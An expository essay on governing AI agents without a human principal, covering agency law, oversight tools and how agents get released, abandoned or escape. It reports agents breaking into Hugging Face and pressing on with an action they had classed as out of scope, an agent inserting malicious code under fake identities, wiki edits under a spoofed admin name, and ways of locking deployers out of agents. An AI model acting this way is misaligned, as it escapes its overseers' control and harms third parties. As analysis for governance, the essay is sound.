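# Governing AI agents that have no human principal

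## What a principal does for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with little human involvement. People use agents to search the web, write software, answer customers and buy things. Most agents act on behalf of a principal, a person or company that sets the goal, pays for the computing, has the authority to direct and correct the agent, can stop it, and answers for the harm it does. Some agents have no principal, or could lose the one they had, because someone released them to run alone, abandoned them or failed to contain them. Nearly every tool for governing AI agents is designed for agents that have one.

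### What an agent is made of

A present-day agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the output becomes useful. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) points out that these numbers replace the hand-written rules of older software, which makes the system's decisions hard to interpret or predict.

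A model's weights are a file that anyone who holds it can copy, but the file does nothing until a computer runs it. The computer, usually one with specialised processors, has to load the weights and run a long calculation for each fragment of text, and an agent may go through hundreds of exchanges with its model to finish one job. Electricity and processor time cost money, so an agent stops when the payments stop. A company can own the machines, rent them, or, as is usual, pay a model developer for each request and never hold the weights. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that almost all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A price rise or an outage at one developer therefore affects many agents at once.

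Ordinary software, often called scaffolding, surrounds the model. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt sorts its functions into planning, memory and tool use. Planning breaks a large task into smaller ones. Memory stores information outside the model so that the agent can use it at the next step or a week later. Tools connect the agent to other software, such as a search engine, a company database or a payment service.

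A twelve-person firm might use an agent to book its travel. An employee emails that she has to see a client in Lisbon on the 14th and 15th. The email triggers the scaffolding, which passes it to the model with the firm's travel policy and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to search for flights. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the results as text, the model then outputs a request to check the employee's calendar, and the loop continues until the model outputs an instruction to charge the company card. A conventional booking script could do much of this, but its designers would have fixed the permitted steps in advance, and a full hotel or a rail strike would halt it unless someone had written a rule for that case. The agent generates its next step from whatever has just happened, which makes it useful and also means that nobody at the firm has a complete list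 of what it might do.

### Principals and agents in economics and law

Economists and lawyers were studying what goes wrong when one party acts for another long before AI agents existed. In what economists call the principal-agent problem, the agent's behaviour diverges from the principal's goals, and the principal can see only part of that behaviour. The resulting losses, plus what the principal spends on structuring and monitoring the work, are known as agency costs. Spending more on oversight can reduce the losses, but it can also cancel the benefit of delegating. The owner of the travel firm could recheck every fare, but delegation would save no time if checking took as long as booking.

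The common law of agency, a body of rules made mostly by judges, governs the same relationship by imposing duties. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. A human travel agent in such a relationship must follow lawful instructions, stay within the authority given, pass on facts the client would want to know, and put the client's interests first.

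Software fits this only loosely. The same *Restatement* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which can be neither principals nor agents, but it qualifies this with "at present". Scholars disagree about whether the rule should last. Kolt avoids the dispute by using agency law to analyze AI agents without asking how courts would apply it to them. Calling the travel firm a principal in this sense describes what it does for its agent, not its exact legal position.

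### Five things the firm supplies

The firm supplies the agent's goal and governs the agent by instructing it. Instructions are always incomplete. Kolt discusses an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what kinds of transaction to enter or which customers to target. "Book sensible travel" is incomplete in the same way. Agency law handles such gaps by requiring a human agent to infer, reasonably, what the principal wants and in some circumstances to ask. Some AI researchers propose something similar for AI agents, which would remain uncertain about their principal's goals and so seek clarification more often. Either way, someone has to be there to answer the agent's questions and to change the goal when the firm's needs change.

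A principal also supplies resources, such as the account with the model developer, the company card, the passwords and the mailbox. It can control the agent by limiting this budget, which includes permissions as well as money. Such limits work even if no one understands the model. If the card refuses charges above €1,500, the agent cannot use it to buy a €4,000 ticket, whatever its reasoning. Tang and Saadé give the example of a financial agent that needs human authorisation for any transaction above a set threshold. Singapore's digital ministry, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), likewise advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it. However, limits on single tools can miss what tools do in combination, a danger Tang and Saadé also raise. For a booking agent, access to staff passports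 and the ability to send email are each fairly harmless, but together they allow it to email the passports to a fraudulent hotel that asks for them.

A principal also monitors the agent, using a log of what the agent did and on whose authority. A useful log for the travel agent would record each search, each purchase, the policy in force at the time and the name of the employee who asked. Existing agents vary in how much monitoring they offer. Of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues examined, ten gave users a detailed trace of actions and reasoning, while twelve offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit.

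Correction ranges from refusing a single payment to switching the agent off, and how much of it a user can do depends on the agent's design. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role left to the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer). A collaborator can take over the work at any moment, while a consultant may be able only to pause the agent and request changes. The essay treats autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from how capable the agent is. The travel firm, for example, could have the same model ask before every purchase or before none.

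Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they surveyed. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop option, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The survey drew on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the products, so some agents may have a stop option that isn't documented. An undocumented option may be of little use to an owner trying to stop an agent that is making wrong bookings.

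Finally, the firm can be held responsible for harm the agent causes. If the agent mistakenly reserves forty rooms at a small hotel and nobody turns up, the hotel can seek to hold the firm liable. Kolt explains that under the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for wrongful conduct within the authority it gave or later approved, and for its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or controlling an agent. Comparable rules for AI could make the developer and the seller liable as well as the user. Kolt would divide responsibility among them according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it.

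Liability also gives the owner a reason to write careful instructions, set the card limit, read the log and learn how to stop the agent. The arrangement can fail even when there is a principal. Joint guidance from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom names "accountability gaps" among the risks of agentic AI.

### How far the usual remedies work

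Principals have traditionally kept human agents in line with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt examines how well each still works when the agent is software that does have a principal.

Of the tools a principal uses to manage a human agent, incentives work least well on AI agents. A human travel agent might earn a bonus for cheap fares and fear losing the contract over a bad one. Both incentives depend on the agent wanting money. In a passage that Kolt quotes, the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey write that an AI system will maximise whatever it is programmed to maximise. Developers could try to make an AI system care about money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver objects that software with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest with whoever it worked for, which is the problem agency law exists to solve.

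Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents tend to fail their principals through disloyalty, whereas AI agents tend to fail through incompetence at an unfamiliar task. A bonus would not help a system that confuses Portland, Maine, with Portland, Oregon. This second argument is less secure than the first. Kolt cites limited but growing evidence of AI systems that pursue something like self-interest, and more evidence of systems that deceive users. As agents become more competent, a larger share of their failures may look like disloyalty. Even so, a commission would have little influence on a system unless it pursued money.

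Monitoring is less of a problem, and in some respects AI agents are easier to monitor than people. Software can record its own activity automatically. Developers can read the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before acting, although this may not reflect what produced the action. Researchers can also run experiments on a model that they could never run on an employee. But Kolt points out that AI agents are fast and numerous, that some of their actions are odd, and that decisions with no clear right answer are difficult to judge.

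Human oversight is also circular, a point Kolt takes from Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, because people would be checking systems meant to outperform people. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they would share the same weaknesses and perhaps encourage misplaced trust. How much these problems matter depends on scale. An owner can read thirty bookings a month, but a company with ten thousand agents cannot read their logs and must trust whatever reads them. Someone other than the monitor also has to act on the problems it finds.

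Enforcement against human agents means ending the relationship, imposing legal penalties or damaging a reputation. Ending the relationship also works with software, though Kolt notes that it may cost too much when a business has come to depend on the agent, and that a sufficiently capable agent might resist being switched off. Fines and prison would not obviously deter a program that values neither money nor liberty, and a program feels no shame when its reputation suffers. Kolt reports a partial answer from Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that the companies that make AI systems care a good deal about reputation and could train their products accordingly.

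Apart from shutting them down, the traditional remedies affect AI agents mainly through people, who can be embarrassed, sued or put out of business. Kolt concludes that governing agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, including better visibility into what agents do and liability for those who build, deploy and use them.

### The same agent with nobody behind it

Now suppose the travel firm closes. The owner moves abroad and forgets about the agent, which has a prepaid balance with the model developer and a card that still works. Mail keeps arriving. A former client, unaware of the closure, writes to ask whether someone could visit in March, and the agent books a flight.

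The tools do not all fail in the same way:

- **Instructions** stay as they were on the firm's last day. Nobody can revise them, and a request for clarification goes to an empty mailbox. Whether the agent then waits or guesses depends on a choice its developer made earlier.
- **Budgets** hold for a while, because the bank's computers enforce the card limit whether or not the firm exists. Nobody lowers the limit, though, or cancels the card. The agent runs until the money does, unless it can earn its own, as a self-sovereign agent would.
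- **Logs** continue to fill up. They might help an investigator later, but no one reads them as the bookings happen.
- **Shutdown** still exists as a button, inside an account whose holder has gone. The model developer or the bank could cut the agent off, but to both of them it looks like a customer in good standing. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, whom Kolt quotes, compares agents that nobody knows how to identify or turn off to space junk, satellites that people launched and then forgot.
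- **Liability** loses its nearest target. The hotel that held a room in March finds a dissolved company with no assets. Unless the law lets it recover from the former owner, the seller of the agent or the model developer, the result is a liability gap, and no one has a financial reason to go looking for the off switch.

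## Agents that act for someone and agents that act for no one

After the travel firm closed, its agent kept running on the same software, but no one had the authority to tell it to do something else. A delegated agent acts for an identifiable principal, while no person or organisation retains authority over an independent agent. The test is whether anyone still has the authority to revoke or override the agent's goals. The authority to switch the agent off counts, because switching it off ends its pursuit of every goal.

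### A test about the present

The question is who has authority over the agent now, regardless of who wrote its goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) builds a formal theory of AI agents around a similar test, which is whether anyone holds a mandate over the agent. A mandate is an authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on a person's behalf and that the person can revoke. Ferreira calls an agent delegated if someone holds a mandate over it and autonomous if no one does, "even if its goals originally came from outside". He writes the mandate at time t as J_t, so an agent is autonomous when J_t = ∅. Because the mandate can change over time, the same agent with the same code and goal can be delegated one month and autonomous the next.

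Suppose a collector sets up an agent to keep an archive of silent films online. She writes its goal herself and pays into an account that only the agent's software can draw on. Then she gives up all claim to the agent and destroys the passwords that would let anyone change its instructions or stop it. The agent is independent even though she wrote its goal, because she kept no authority over it. If she had kept her claim and one working password, even without using it, the agent would be a delegated agent.

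In Ferreira's theory, a message counts as an instruction only if it comes from an authenticated source with authority over the agent, tells the agent to act, and calls for action now. A message that fails any of these conditions is only evidence about the situation. Nobody has authority over an agent without a principal, so no message to it can be an instruction. If the hotel in March had emailed the travel agent begging it to stop making bookings, the email would have been evidence, and the agent might or might not have stopped.

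An independent agent has neither a mandate holder nor an owner. Ferreira's autonomous agent has no mandate holder, but it still has an owner, the party that keeps it running and can shut it down. His example is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. The program plays on nobody's behalf, but the laboratory that runs it can stop it or switch it to another game. Ferreira would not accept an independent agent, because he requires every form of agent to have an identifiable owner who can effectively shut it down.

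Authority over an agent is also narrower than the ability to interfere with it. The model developer could halt the orphaned travel agent by closing its account, much as an electricity company could close a shop by cutting off the supply. But that power doesn't make the developer responsible for the agent's bookings or give it a say in which flights the agent books. The distinction is less clear when one company hosts the model, the scaffolding and the account under terms that let it delete all of them. That company arguably retains authority over the agent, whether or not it has noticed that the customer is gone.

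Agents increasingly get their work from other agents, so applying the test can mean tracing a chain of delegation. Ferreira distinguishes the delegator, whoever assigns a task, from the principal, on whose behalf the work is ultimately done. If the travel agent hands the hotel search to a second agent, the firm is still the principal of both. If the firm no longer exists, the second agent has a delegator but no principal, because a principal has to be a person or an organisation. When the agent at the top of a chain becomes independent, all the agents working under it can therefore become independent at the same time.

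Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, list what anyone dealing with an agent would want to know, including on whose behalf it acts, who authorised it, for how long, and whether that permission can be withdrawn. They assume that these questions have answers ("The human remains the principal"), which is true of the agents they discuss. An independent agent, however, may be traceable only to a person who once authorised it.

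### What independence gets confused with

The most common confusion is between working without supervision and having no principal, partly because people call both autonomy. Ferreira describes a personal assistant with permission to process the sound and video around its user. A colleague asks the user for a revised report by Friday, and the user agrees. Without being told to, the assistant records the obligation, finds that Friday is already full, books preparation time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. It doesn't send anything, because the user's policy forbids unconfirmed messages. The assistant does this work under a standing mandate that the user can revoke at any time. Rankings of autonomy like the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* measure how much a user takes part, but a user who takes no part may still keep every right to step in.

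Disobedience is also distinct from having no principal. A rogue agent acts against the law or the wishes of those responsible for it, and it may well have a principal. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes a case from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During a security test, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created several fake identities to win a human reviewer's approval. The institute had not authorized this, but it was responsible for the agent throughout. The film archive is the opposite case, an agent that nobody can direct and that harms no one.

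Harm to outsiders also does not show that an agent has escaped its principal's control. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waitlist to somebody else's AI assistant. The assistant may have looked out of control to the gym-goer, but it had a user, who benefited.

An agent can also have an owner whom outsiders cannot trace. Techdirt describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Some of their edits appeared under what looked like an administrator's name, spelled with a Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin letter. A visitor to the wiki would not have known that the edits came from OpenAI's agents. An investigation could still identify OpenAI as their owner, whereas an agent with no principal has no one for an investigation to find.

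Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that an agent can end up running itself without being sentient or a person. If it is capable enough and has a long-term objective, it has reason to keep its money, computing power and passwords, because losing them would make almost any goal harder to reach. For example, the film archive can't stay online unless the agent pays the hosting bill, and the agent can do that without having feelings about its own survival. Experiments can test whether agents do behave this way without settling whether they are conscious.

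### Sovereign agents and rogue agents

Ball uses "sovereign" for agents that no human can shut down, because their weights sit in no single place and they pay for their own computing. The term is close to "self-sovereign agent", which means an independent agent that also funds itself and can move or copy itself. Ball insists that being sovereign is different from being rogue, and his example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents were rogue because no human had approved the break-in, but they were not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers and somebody could have shut them down as a last resort. An agent can therefore be rogue, sovereign, both or neither.

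| | Not rogue | Rogue |
|---|---|---|
| Not sovereign | A travel agent books flights within its firm's policy, using an account the firm can close. | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without approval while running on OpenAI's computers. |
| Sovereign | An agent with copies at several cloud providers pays its bills through lawful freelance work (hypothetical). | An agent with copies at several cloud providers pays its bills through extortion (hypothetical). |

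Ball expects both kinds of sovereign agent to appear, and his proposals for governing them depend on the lawful kind being possible. The freelance agent is independent even though it works for customers, because no customer can change what it does with its earnings or stop it from taking the next job. It is still a difficult case for the test, because each customer can cancel their own job, which may make the agent look like a delegated one with many principals.

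"Rogue" also covers different failings depending on whether an agent has a principal. A delegated agent can defy its principal or break the law without doing both. A fraudster's agent that sends exactly the emails it was built to send is obedient but unlawful, and the remedy is to pursue the fraudster. The agent that defied the AI Security Institute had a principal who wanted it stopped. A sovereign agent has no one whose wishes carry authority, so the law is the only standard left, and most law is addressed to people and companies.

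After the firm's closure, the travel agent has no principal, so it is independent. It isn't sovereign, because it cannot move itself and the model developer could cut it off. It therefore belongs in the upper row of the table, beside agents that have attentive owners. Anyone who looks only for sovereign agents will overlook abandoned ones, which can come about with far less technical ability.

A classification by Oliver Sourbut sorts events instead of agents. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, worries that people who use "rogue AI" for everything will talk past each other, overreacting to some events and underreacting to others. He distinguishes four types:

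- **Breaking in** is unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this constantly, and Sourbut regards the damage, though it costs trillions of dollars a year, as largely manageable.
- **Breaking out** is leaving the closed environment in which a developer has placed the agent.
- **Full escape** goes further than leaving a test environment. In Ball's terms, it would mean that the weights no longer run only on the developer's computers.
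- **Insider infiltration** is an attack from a position of trust inside an organisation.

Sourbut writes that AI agents have already broken in and broken out, and that full escape and infiltration remain hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". The OpenAI agents did the first two, and OpenAI kept its authority over them. Infiltration need not end anyone's authority either, at least at first, because an infiltrator is useful only while it appears to work for its employer. Full escape, by contrast, would leave an agent beyond its developer's reach. But independence can also arise without any of the four, as it did for the film archive, whose owner broke no rule and fought off no attack. The number of rogue incidents is therefore a poor guide to how many independent agents exist.

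### Hard cases

A self-driving taxi has no driver, and its passengers choose only the destination. It is still a delegated agent, because the company that runs it can change where it operates, recall it to the depot or retire it permanently. In Ferreira's vocabulary, the passenger is a delegator, who assigns a task but is not the party to whom the taxi ultimately answers. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, observes that no Tesla has ever started ignoring traffic laws to pursue its own goals, and offers this as evidence that an AI system can be powerful without giving people reason to fear it will go rogue. The example also suggests that independence has little to do with skill. If the taxi company dissolved, no creditor took possession of the cars, and one of them went on collecting fares and paying for its own charging, that car would become an independent agent without driving any better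 than before.

**An assistant whose owner never checks it** may get no more guidance than the orphaned travel agent. The owner gave it access to her mail two years ago and hasn't opened the settings since, but it is still delegated because she could open them at any time. Anyone the assistant harms can write to her, and she can quickly stop it. However, neglect can gradually become abandonment, with no single day marking the change. She forgets which email address the account uses, the address lapses, and eventually she dies, leaving heirs who have never heard of the assistant. A mandate that expired unless its holder renewed it would remove some of the doubt, which is a good reason for Komaitis and Chowdhury to ask how long an authorisation lasts.

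**An agent owned by a leaderless online collective** is harder to classify. Several thousand strangers might hold voting tokens in a shared fund that pays for an agent to trade on their behalf. No member can direct the agent alone, but the same is true of shareholders in a large company. If members can vote to replace the agent's goals and the software carries out the result, the collective retains authority and the agent is delegated. If the founders wrote the goals into code that no vote can change, the members are more like donors than owners.

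Most real collectives would probably fall in between. A group's rules might allow a change of goals when half of all tokens are voted in favour, even though turnout has never passed 5%. Its members have authority on paper but will never reach a decision in practice. It seems better to judge such a group by whether its procedure could plausibly produce a decision in time to matter than by whether a procedure exists. A court would also have to decide whether a crowd with no officers and no address is an organisation at all.

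**An agent with a hidden owner** is delegated. The owner reads its reports and adjusts its targets through an anonymous account, but to everyone else it looks exactly like a sovereign agent. This helps the owner, because people stop searching for a principal once they believe there isn't one. Investigators can prove that an agent has an owner by finding one, but a failed search doesn't prove that it has none. Komaitis and Chowdhury warn of a milder version of this problem, in which an action passes through so many agents, platforms and tools that records of who did what survive while accountability "disappears in practice".

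Authority over an agent has two parts, and an owner can have the right to stop an agent without the means to do it. Suppose a company's agent has copied itself to rented computers in four countries and changed its own passwords. The company still owns the software. It can announce that the agent no longer acts for it, and no court would dispute its right to switch the agent off, but none of this affects the computers. Ferreira distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for someone, from shutting it down, which ends its operation. The company can still revoke the mandate, but the agent will keep running.

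A party can also have practical control over an agent without legal authority over it. Each of the four firms renting out the computers could delete the copy it hosts, but none of them has any right to direct the agent or any idea that it should. Ferreira gives an everyday example of this division, in which a vendor operates an agent for a customer who holds the mandate. That arrangement works because the vendor and the customer can call each other.

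Whether to call the copied agent independent depends on the purpose. For deciding who should pay for the damage, the company's legal position matters, and treating the agent as independent would let the company escape liability through its own failure to contain it. For predicting whether the damage will continue, only practical authority over the agent matters. Gruetzemacher (2026), who writes about responding to such emergencies, focuses on practical authority and adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which concerns AI systems operating outside anyone's control. An agent is fully independent when both legal and practical authority over it are gone. When only practical authority is gone, it is more accurate to say that the agent's owner has lost control of it.

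Even an owner with both kinds of authority won't stop an agent without knowing there is a reason to. OpenAI could have halted its agents at any point, but Ball notes that they reached Hugging Face without any human knowing.

### The objection that the words mislead

Several writers object to calling agents "rogue" or "independent." They argue that people trained every agent, gave it tools and switched it on, so these words misdescribe software and excuse the companies that made it.

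The artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio gives the fullest version of this argument in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, which goes through the human decisions behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI turned off its models' safety mechanisms to test how well they could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI gave the agents no way to give up. It also left them a route to the internet, through a program that fetched software packages for them, and failed to monitor what they did. Salvaggio reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the unsolved set. He also objects to the news coverage's count of "1,200 agents", which were one model running 1,200 times. He thinks that attributing a mind to them makes ordinary engineering failures look like an emerging intelligence, and writes that leaving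 out the human decisions leaves a "system from nowhere".

Other critics focus on blame. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that OpenAI's agents did things the company hadn't predicted but apparently hadn't prohibited either, and that calling them rogue excuses the company. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agents in a separate case at Anthropic did "exactly what human beings told them to do". Anika Collier Navaroli, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), compares the agents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering how passwords had worked at the last hotel, which nobody would call escaping containment. She passes on advice from the Associated Press that reporters describe a system's function and performance, and name its makers and the people it may affect.

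Some of these claims are stronger than the evidence. Salvaggio himself quotes a line of text that investigators recovered from one of OpenAI's agents. It describes the attack as "outside intended scope" but recommends continuing, because the task was impossible and other agents were already doing it. Even if the agent has no mind, this differs from following orders, since the agent went ahead with an action that its own output had classed as outside its task. The agent was rogue in the plain sense that it acted against the wishes of those responsible.

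Rejecting the word "rogue" doesn't make the incidents less serious, and Techdirt, Furze and Haggstrom disagree more about the label than about the danger. Techdirt calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism but still treats the incidents as grave. Furze denies that any of the recent cases is a rogue AI and thinks that is exactly the reason to worry. Haggstrom's *Going rogue*, a response to an article that denied OpenAI's models had gone rogue, calls the break-in the clearest warning shot so far that AI may be nearing catastrophically dangerous levels of ability.

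"Independent" needs a different defence, because the sceptics' examples are all agents that had an owner. In those cases it is right to look past the software to the company that owned it, but it doesn't follow that every agent will have an owner. Who controls an agent now is a separate question from where it came from. A navy may be entirely to blame when a sea mine it laid breaks loose and sinks a ship, but it still cannot call the mine back. Higgins writes that AI cannot take independent actions. If he means actions that spring from a free will of its own, his claim is compatible with the definition of an independent agent, which requires only that nobody retains the authority to make the agent do otherwise.

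The sceptics are still right about a good deal. An agent becomes independent because people release it, abandon it or fail to contain it. The film archive is independent in the sense that its founder can no longer stop it, but this does not settle whether she should answer for what it does. Komaitis and Chowdhury are also right that operational autonomy is not moral or legal agency. An agent does not acquire responsibilities just by running alone, and certainly not ones that would relieve its maker of responsibility.

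A company facing a lawsuit would find it convenient to describe its agent as beyond anyone's control, and a hidden owner would find it even more so. An agent's surprising behavior is not evidence that it is independent, because it can surprise a company that could switch it off immediately. Outsiders can rarely see who holds the passwords, so it makes sense to presume that an agent has a principal and to expect whoever built or deployed it to show otherwise.

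## How an agent can lose its principal and keep running

An agent can outlast its principal only if everyone with authority over it loses or gives up that authority, and the agent gets money or computing power from somewhere else. The travel agent met the first condition when its firm closed, but would fail the second when its prepaid balance ran out. Most of the doubt about self-sovereign agents concerns the second condition, because losing a principal is easy. Someone can release an agent on purpose, its owner can die or forget about it, it can escape, or its designer can lock out even the person who deploys it.

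### Release, abandonment and escape

Deliberate release requires only a person who wants to do it, like the collector with her film archive. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares such people to the founders of Bitcoin and of the GNU free-software project, who launched their systems as experiments and not for profit. The paper also describes a commercial motive. An agent that depended on no single platform might earn more in the long run, because many of the risks a money-making agent faces come from platforms that suspend accounts or change their rules.

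Whether such a developer has given up control depends on who holds the money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself, all using cryptocurrency wallets, which anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend from without a bank or proof of identity. Each copy could keep its own wallet and all its earnings. All the copies could share one wallet with the developer, who could restrain them by withdrawing the money. Or each copy could keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. The tax is the most troubling arrangement for everyone else, since the developer could keep drawing an income from agents that no one can stop. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

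A group called Conway Research advertises release as the purpose of its open-source project, Automaton. The project's creator, known as Sigil, describes a self-replicating agent with "No human operator required" and adds that "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." COAI Research's *Position*, a critical commentary on the project, calls its central claim provocative. Sigil's description is evidence of what he or she set out to build, but it doesn't show that an agent has supported itself. Sigil also reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, and a server's owner can shut it down.

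An agent can lose its principal without anyone deciding to abandon it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) lists three ways this can happen to an agent that holds its own cryptocurrency: the owner dies, the owner loses the keys that control the agent, or the members of the online collective that owns it lose interest. Payments continue as before because the cryptographic key check doesn't depend on whether the keyholder is alive.

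Hu and Fangting call an agent feral when it keeps running after losing its principal in this way. The word comes from biology, where it describes domesticated animals or their descendants that sustain themselves outside human control. Feral populations don't turn back into their wild ancestors but develop in new directions, and the harm they do comes from being good at surviving, not from any defect. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. A feral agent would likewise keep the skills it had under its owner, and its behaviour could drift with no one to correct it.

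*Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a work of speculative design, which explores a possible future by inventing objects from it. It presents a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, for passing agents to human heirs, and the bereaved families in it are also fictional. Real abandoned agents are likely to be less dramatic and shorter-lived, because ordinary payment systems contain some accidental safeguards. Cards expire, subscriptions lapse, and banks freeze the accounts of customers they know to have died.

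A cryptocurrency wallet has none of these safeguards. Hu and Fangting write that an agent on a blockchain cannot die but "can only go bankrupt", since anyone can revive it decades later by sending it money. This is more convincing for the wallet than for the rest of the agent, because a language model runs on rented machines, and sending money would revive the agent only if somebody had kept a working copy of the software.

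An agent can lose its principal by escaping from an owner who wants to keep it. The best-known recent case of an agent getting out of a test is the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before that disclosure, without knowing whose models were involved. Booth cites observers who call the incident the first real-world loss of control, although the agents escaped from a test and not from OpenAI.

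To escape completely, an agent has to take its model with it or find another one. An agent built on a closed model could copy its scaffolding to any machine, but every request would still go to the model's developer, who could refuse it. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because the weights are published for anyone to download and an agent needs only a computer to run them.

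### Locking out the deployer

A designer can also build an agent so that its deployer can never regain access to it. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains the three technologies that make this possible.

- **A blockchain** is a shared record that thousands of independent computers keep and check. Programs stored on it, known as smart contracts, run exactly as written, and even their authors cannot change or stop them unless they wrote in a way to do so.
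- **A trusted execution environment** is a sealed area of a processor. The owner of the machine cannot see into it or alter what runs there, though the chip can prove to outsiders which code is running. An agent that generates its keys inside one can keep them from every human, including its deployer.
- **A decentralised computing network** is a marketplace where strangers rent out their machines for cryptocurrency, so an agent can buy processor time without an account at a cloud company.

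A deployer can start an agent in a sealed processor, where the agent creates the keys to its own wallet and pays strangers from it for more computing power. From then on, the deployer has no more access to the agent than anyone else does.

Hu and Rong call the result infrastructural sovereignty, meaning that no single party has the practical power to end the agent's operation. The term does not imply rights or legitimacy. The degree of sovereignty, which they call hardness, depends on where the agent runs, not on how capable it is. A highly capable agent on an ordinary cloud service has very little because the cloud company can delete it, while a simple program that follows fixed rules on a blockchain can have a lot. Sovereignty can also be limited to one of an agent's powers. In an experiment called Freysa AI, people tried to talk an agent into releasing a prize fund, and by Hu and Rong's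 account, no human could override its decisions about the money except by persuading it.

Even when no single party can stop an agent on a blockchain, a large enough group of the people who run the blockchain can still stop it by acting together. Hu and Fangting recall that in 2016, stopping one rogue contract, The DAO, required a contested split of the entire Ethereum network, which was slow and bitter but worked. People would be unlikely to go that far for every agent that sends spam.

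Hu and Rong count six layers beneath and around such an agent, from undersea cables up to the agent's own software. They write that the agent gains protection from each layer but remains vulnerable to a failure at any of them. The vulnerability matters more than the protection. If an agent has keys that nobody can extract but gets all its customers through one social media account, putting it out of business is about as hard as getting that account suspended.

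### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Truth Terminal is the usual example of an AI agent that got rich. The researcher Andy Ayrey made the chatbot by adapting an open-weight model. He gave it an account on X, where it posted about a joke religion and about ideas that spread. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October 2024 somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the religion, and an X user asked the bot for a wallet address so that people could send it tokens. It soon held about 1.93 million of them, worth about $1 million at 52 cents each. The price then plunged because someone took a spelling mistake in the bot's posts as proof that a human was writing them.

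The spelling mistake proved nothing, but a human was involved. Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the bot would answer. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money, but Lazar calls these attempts pointless because it could act only through Ayrey. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey describes choosing among the model's possible continuations and steering it towards the more novel ones. The bot did not create the coin, although one academic account says it did. Lazar, writing within days of the event, attributes the coin to an unknown person. Truth Terminal was a delegated agent with an unusually attentive principal. Its money came from a gift and a speculative craze, neither of which could be relied on to happen again.

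Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a decentralised computing network, launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as an experiment in breeding agents. Each agent ran in sealed processors, held its own wallet, and posted on X to promote a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on attention. Money from the coin paid for the agent's computing. An agent whose coin reached a total value of $500,000 could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. Under the rules, an agent that failed to reach that target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to delete itself.

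In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months, reading the original agent's posts (about 17,000), tracing payments and interviewing two of the developers. The system worked as intended. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, with two in the first, six in the second, four in the third and one in the fourth. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were dead, but the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet and a coin valued at $1.1 million.

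The developers had planned not to intervene, but the agents needed their help. Automated traders, known as snipers, watched the wallets that paid for new coins and bought up the supply as soon as each one appeared, which killed off an entire generation. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over several launches, and when legitimate buyers complained, they wrote another. X also had power over the agents, since it limits how much an account can post, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend bots it considers manipulative.

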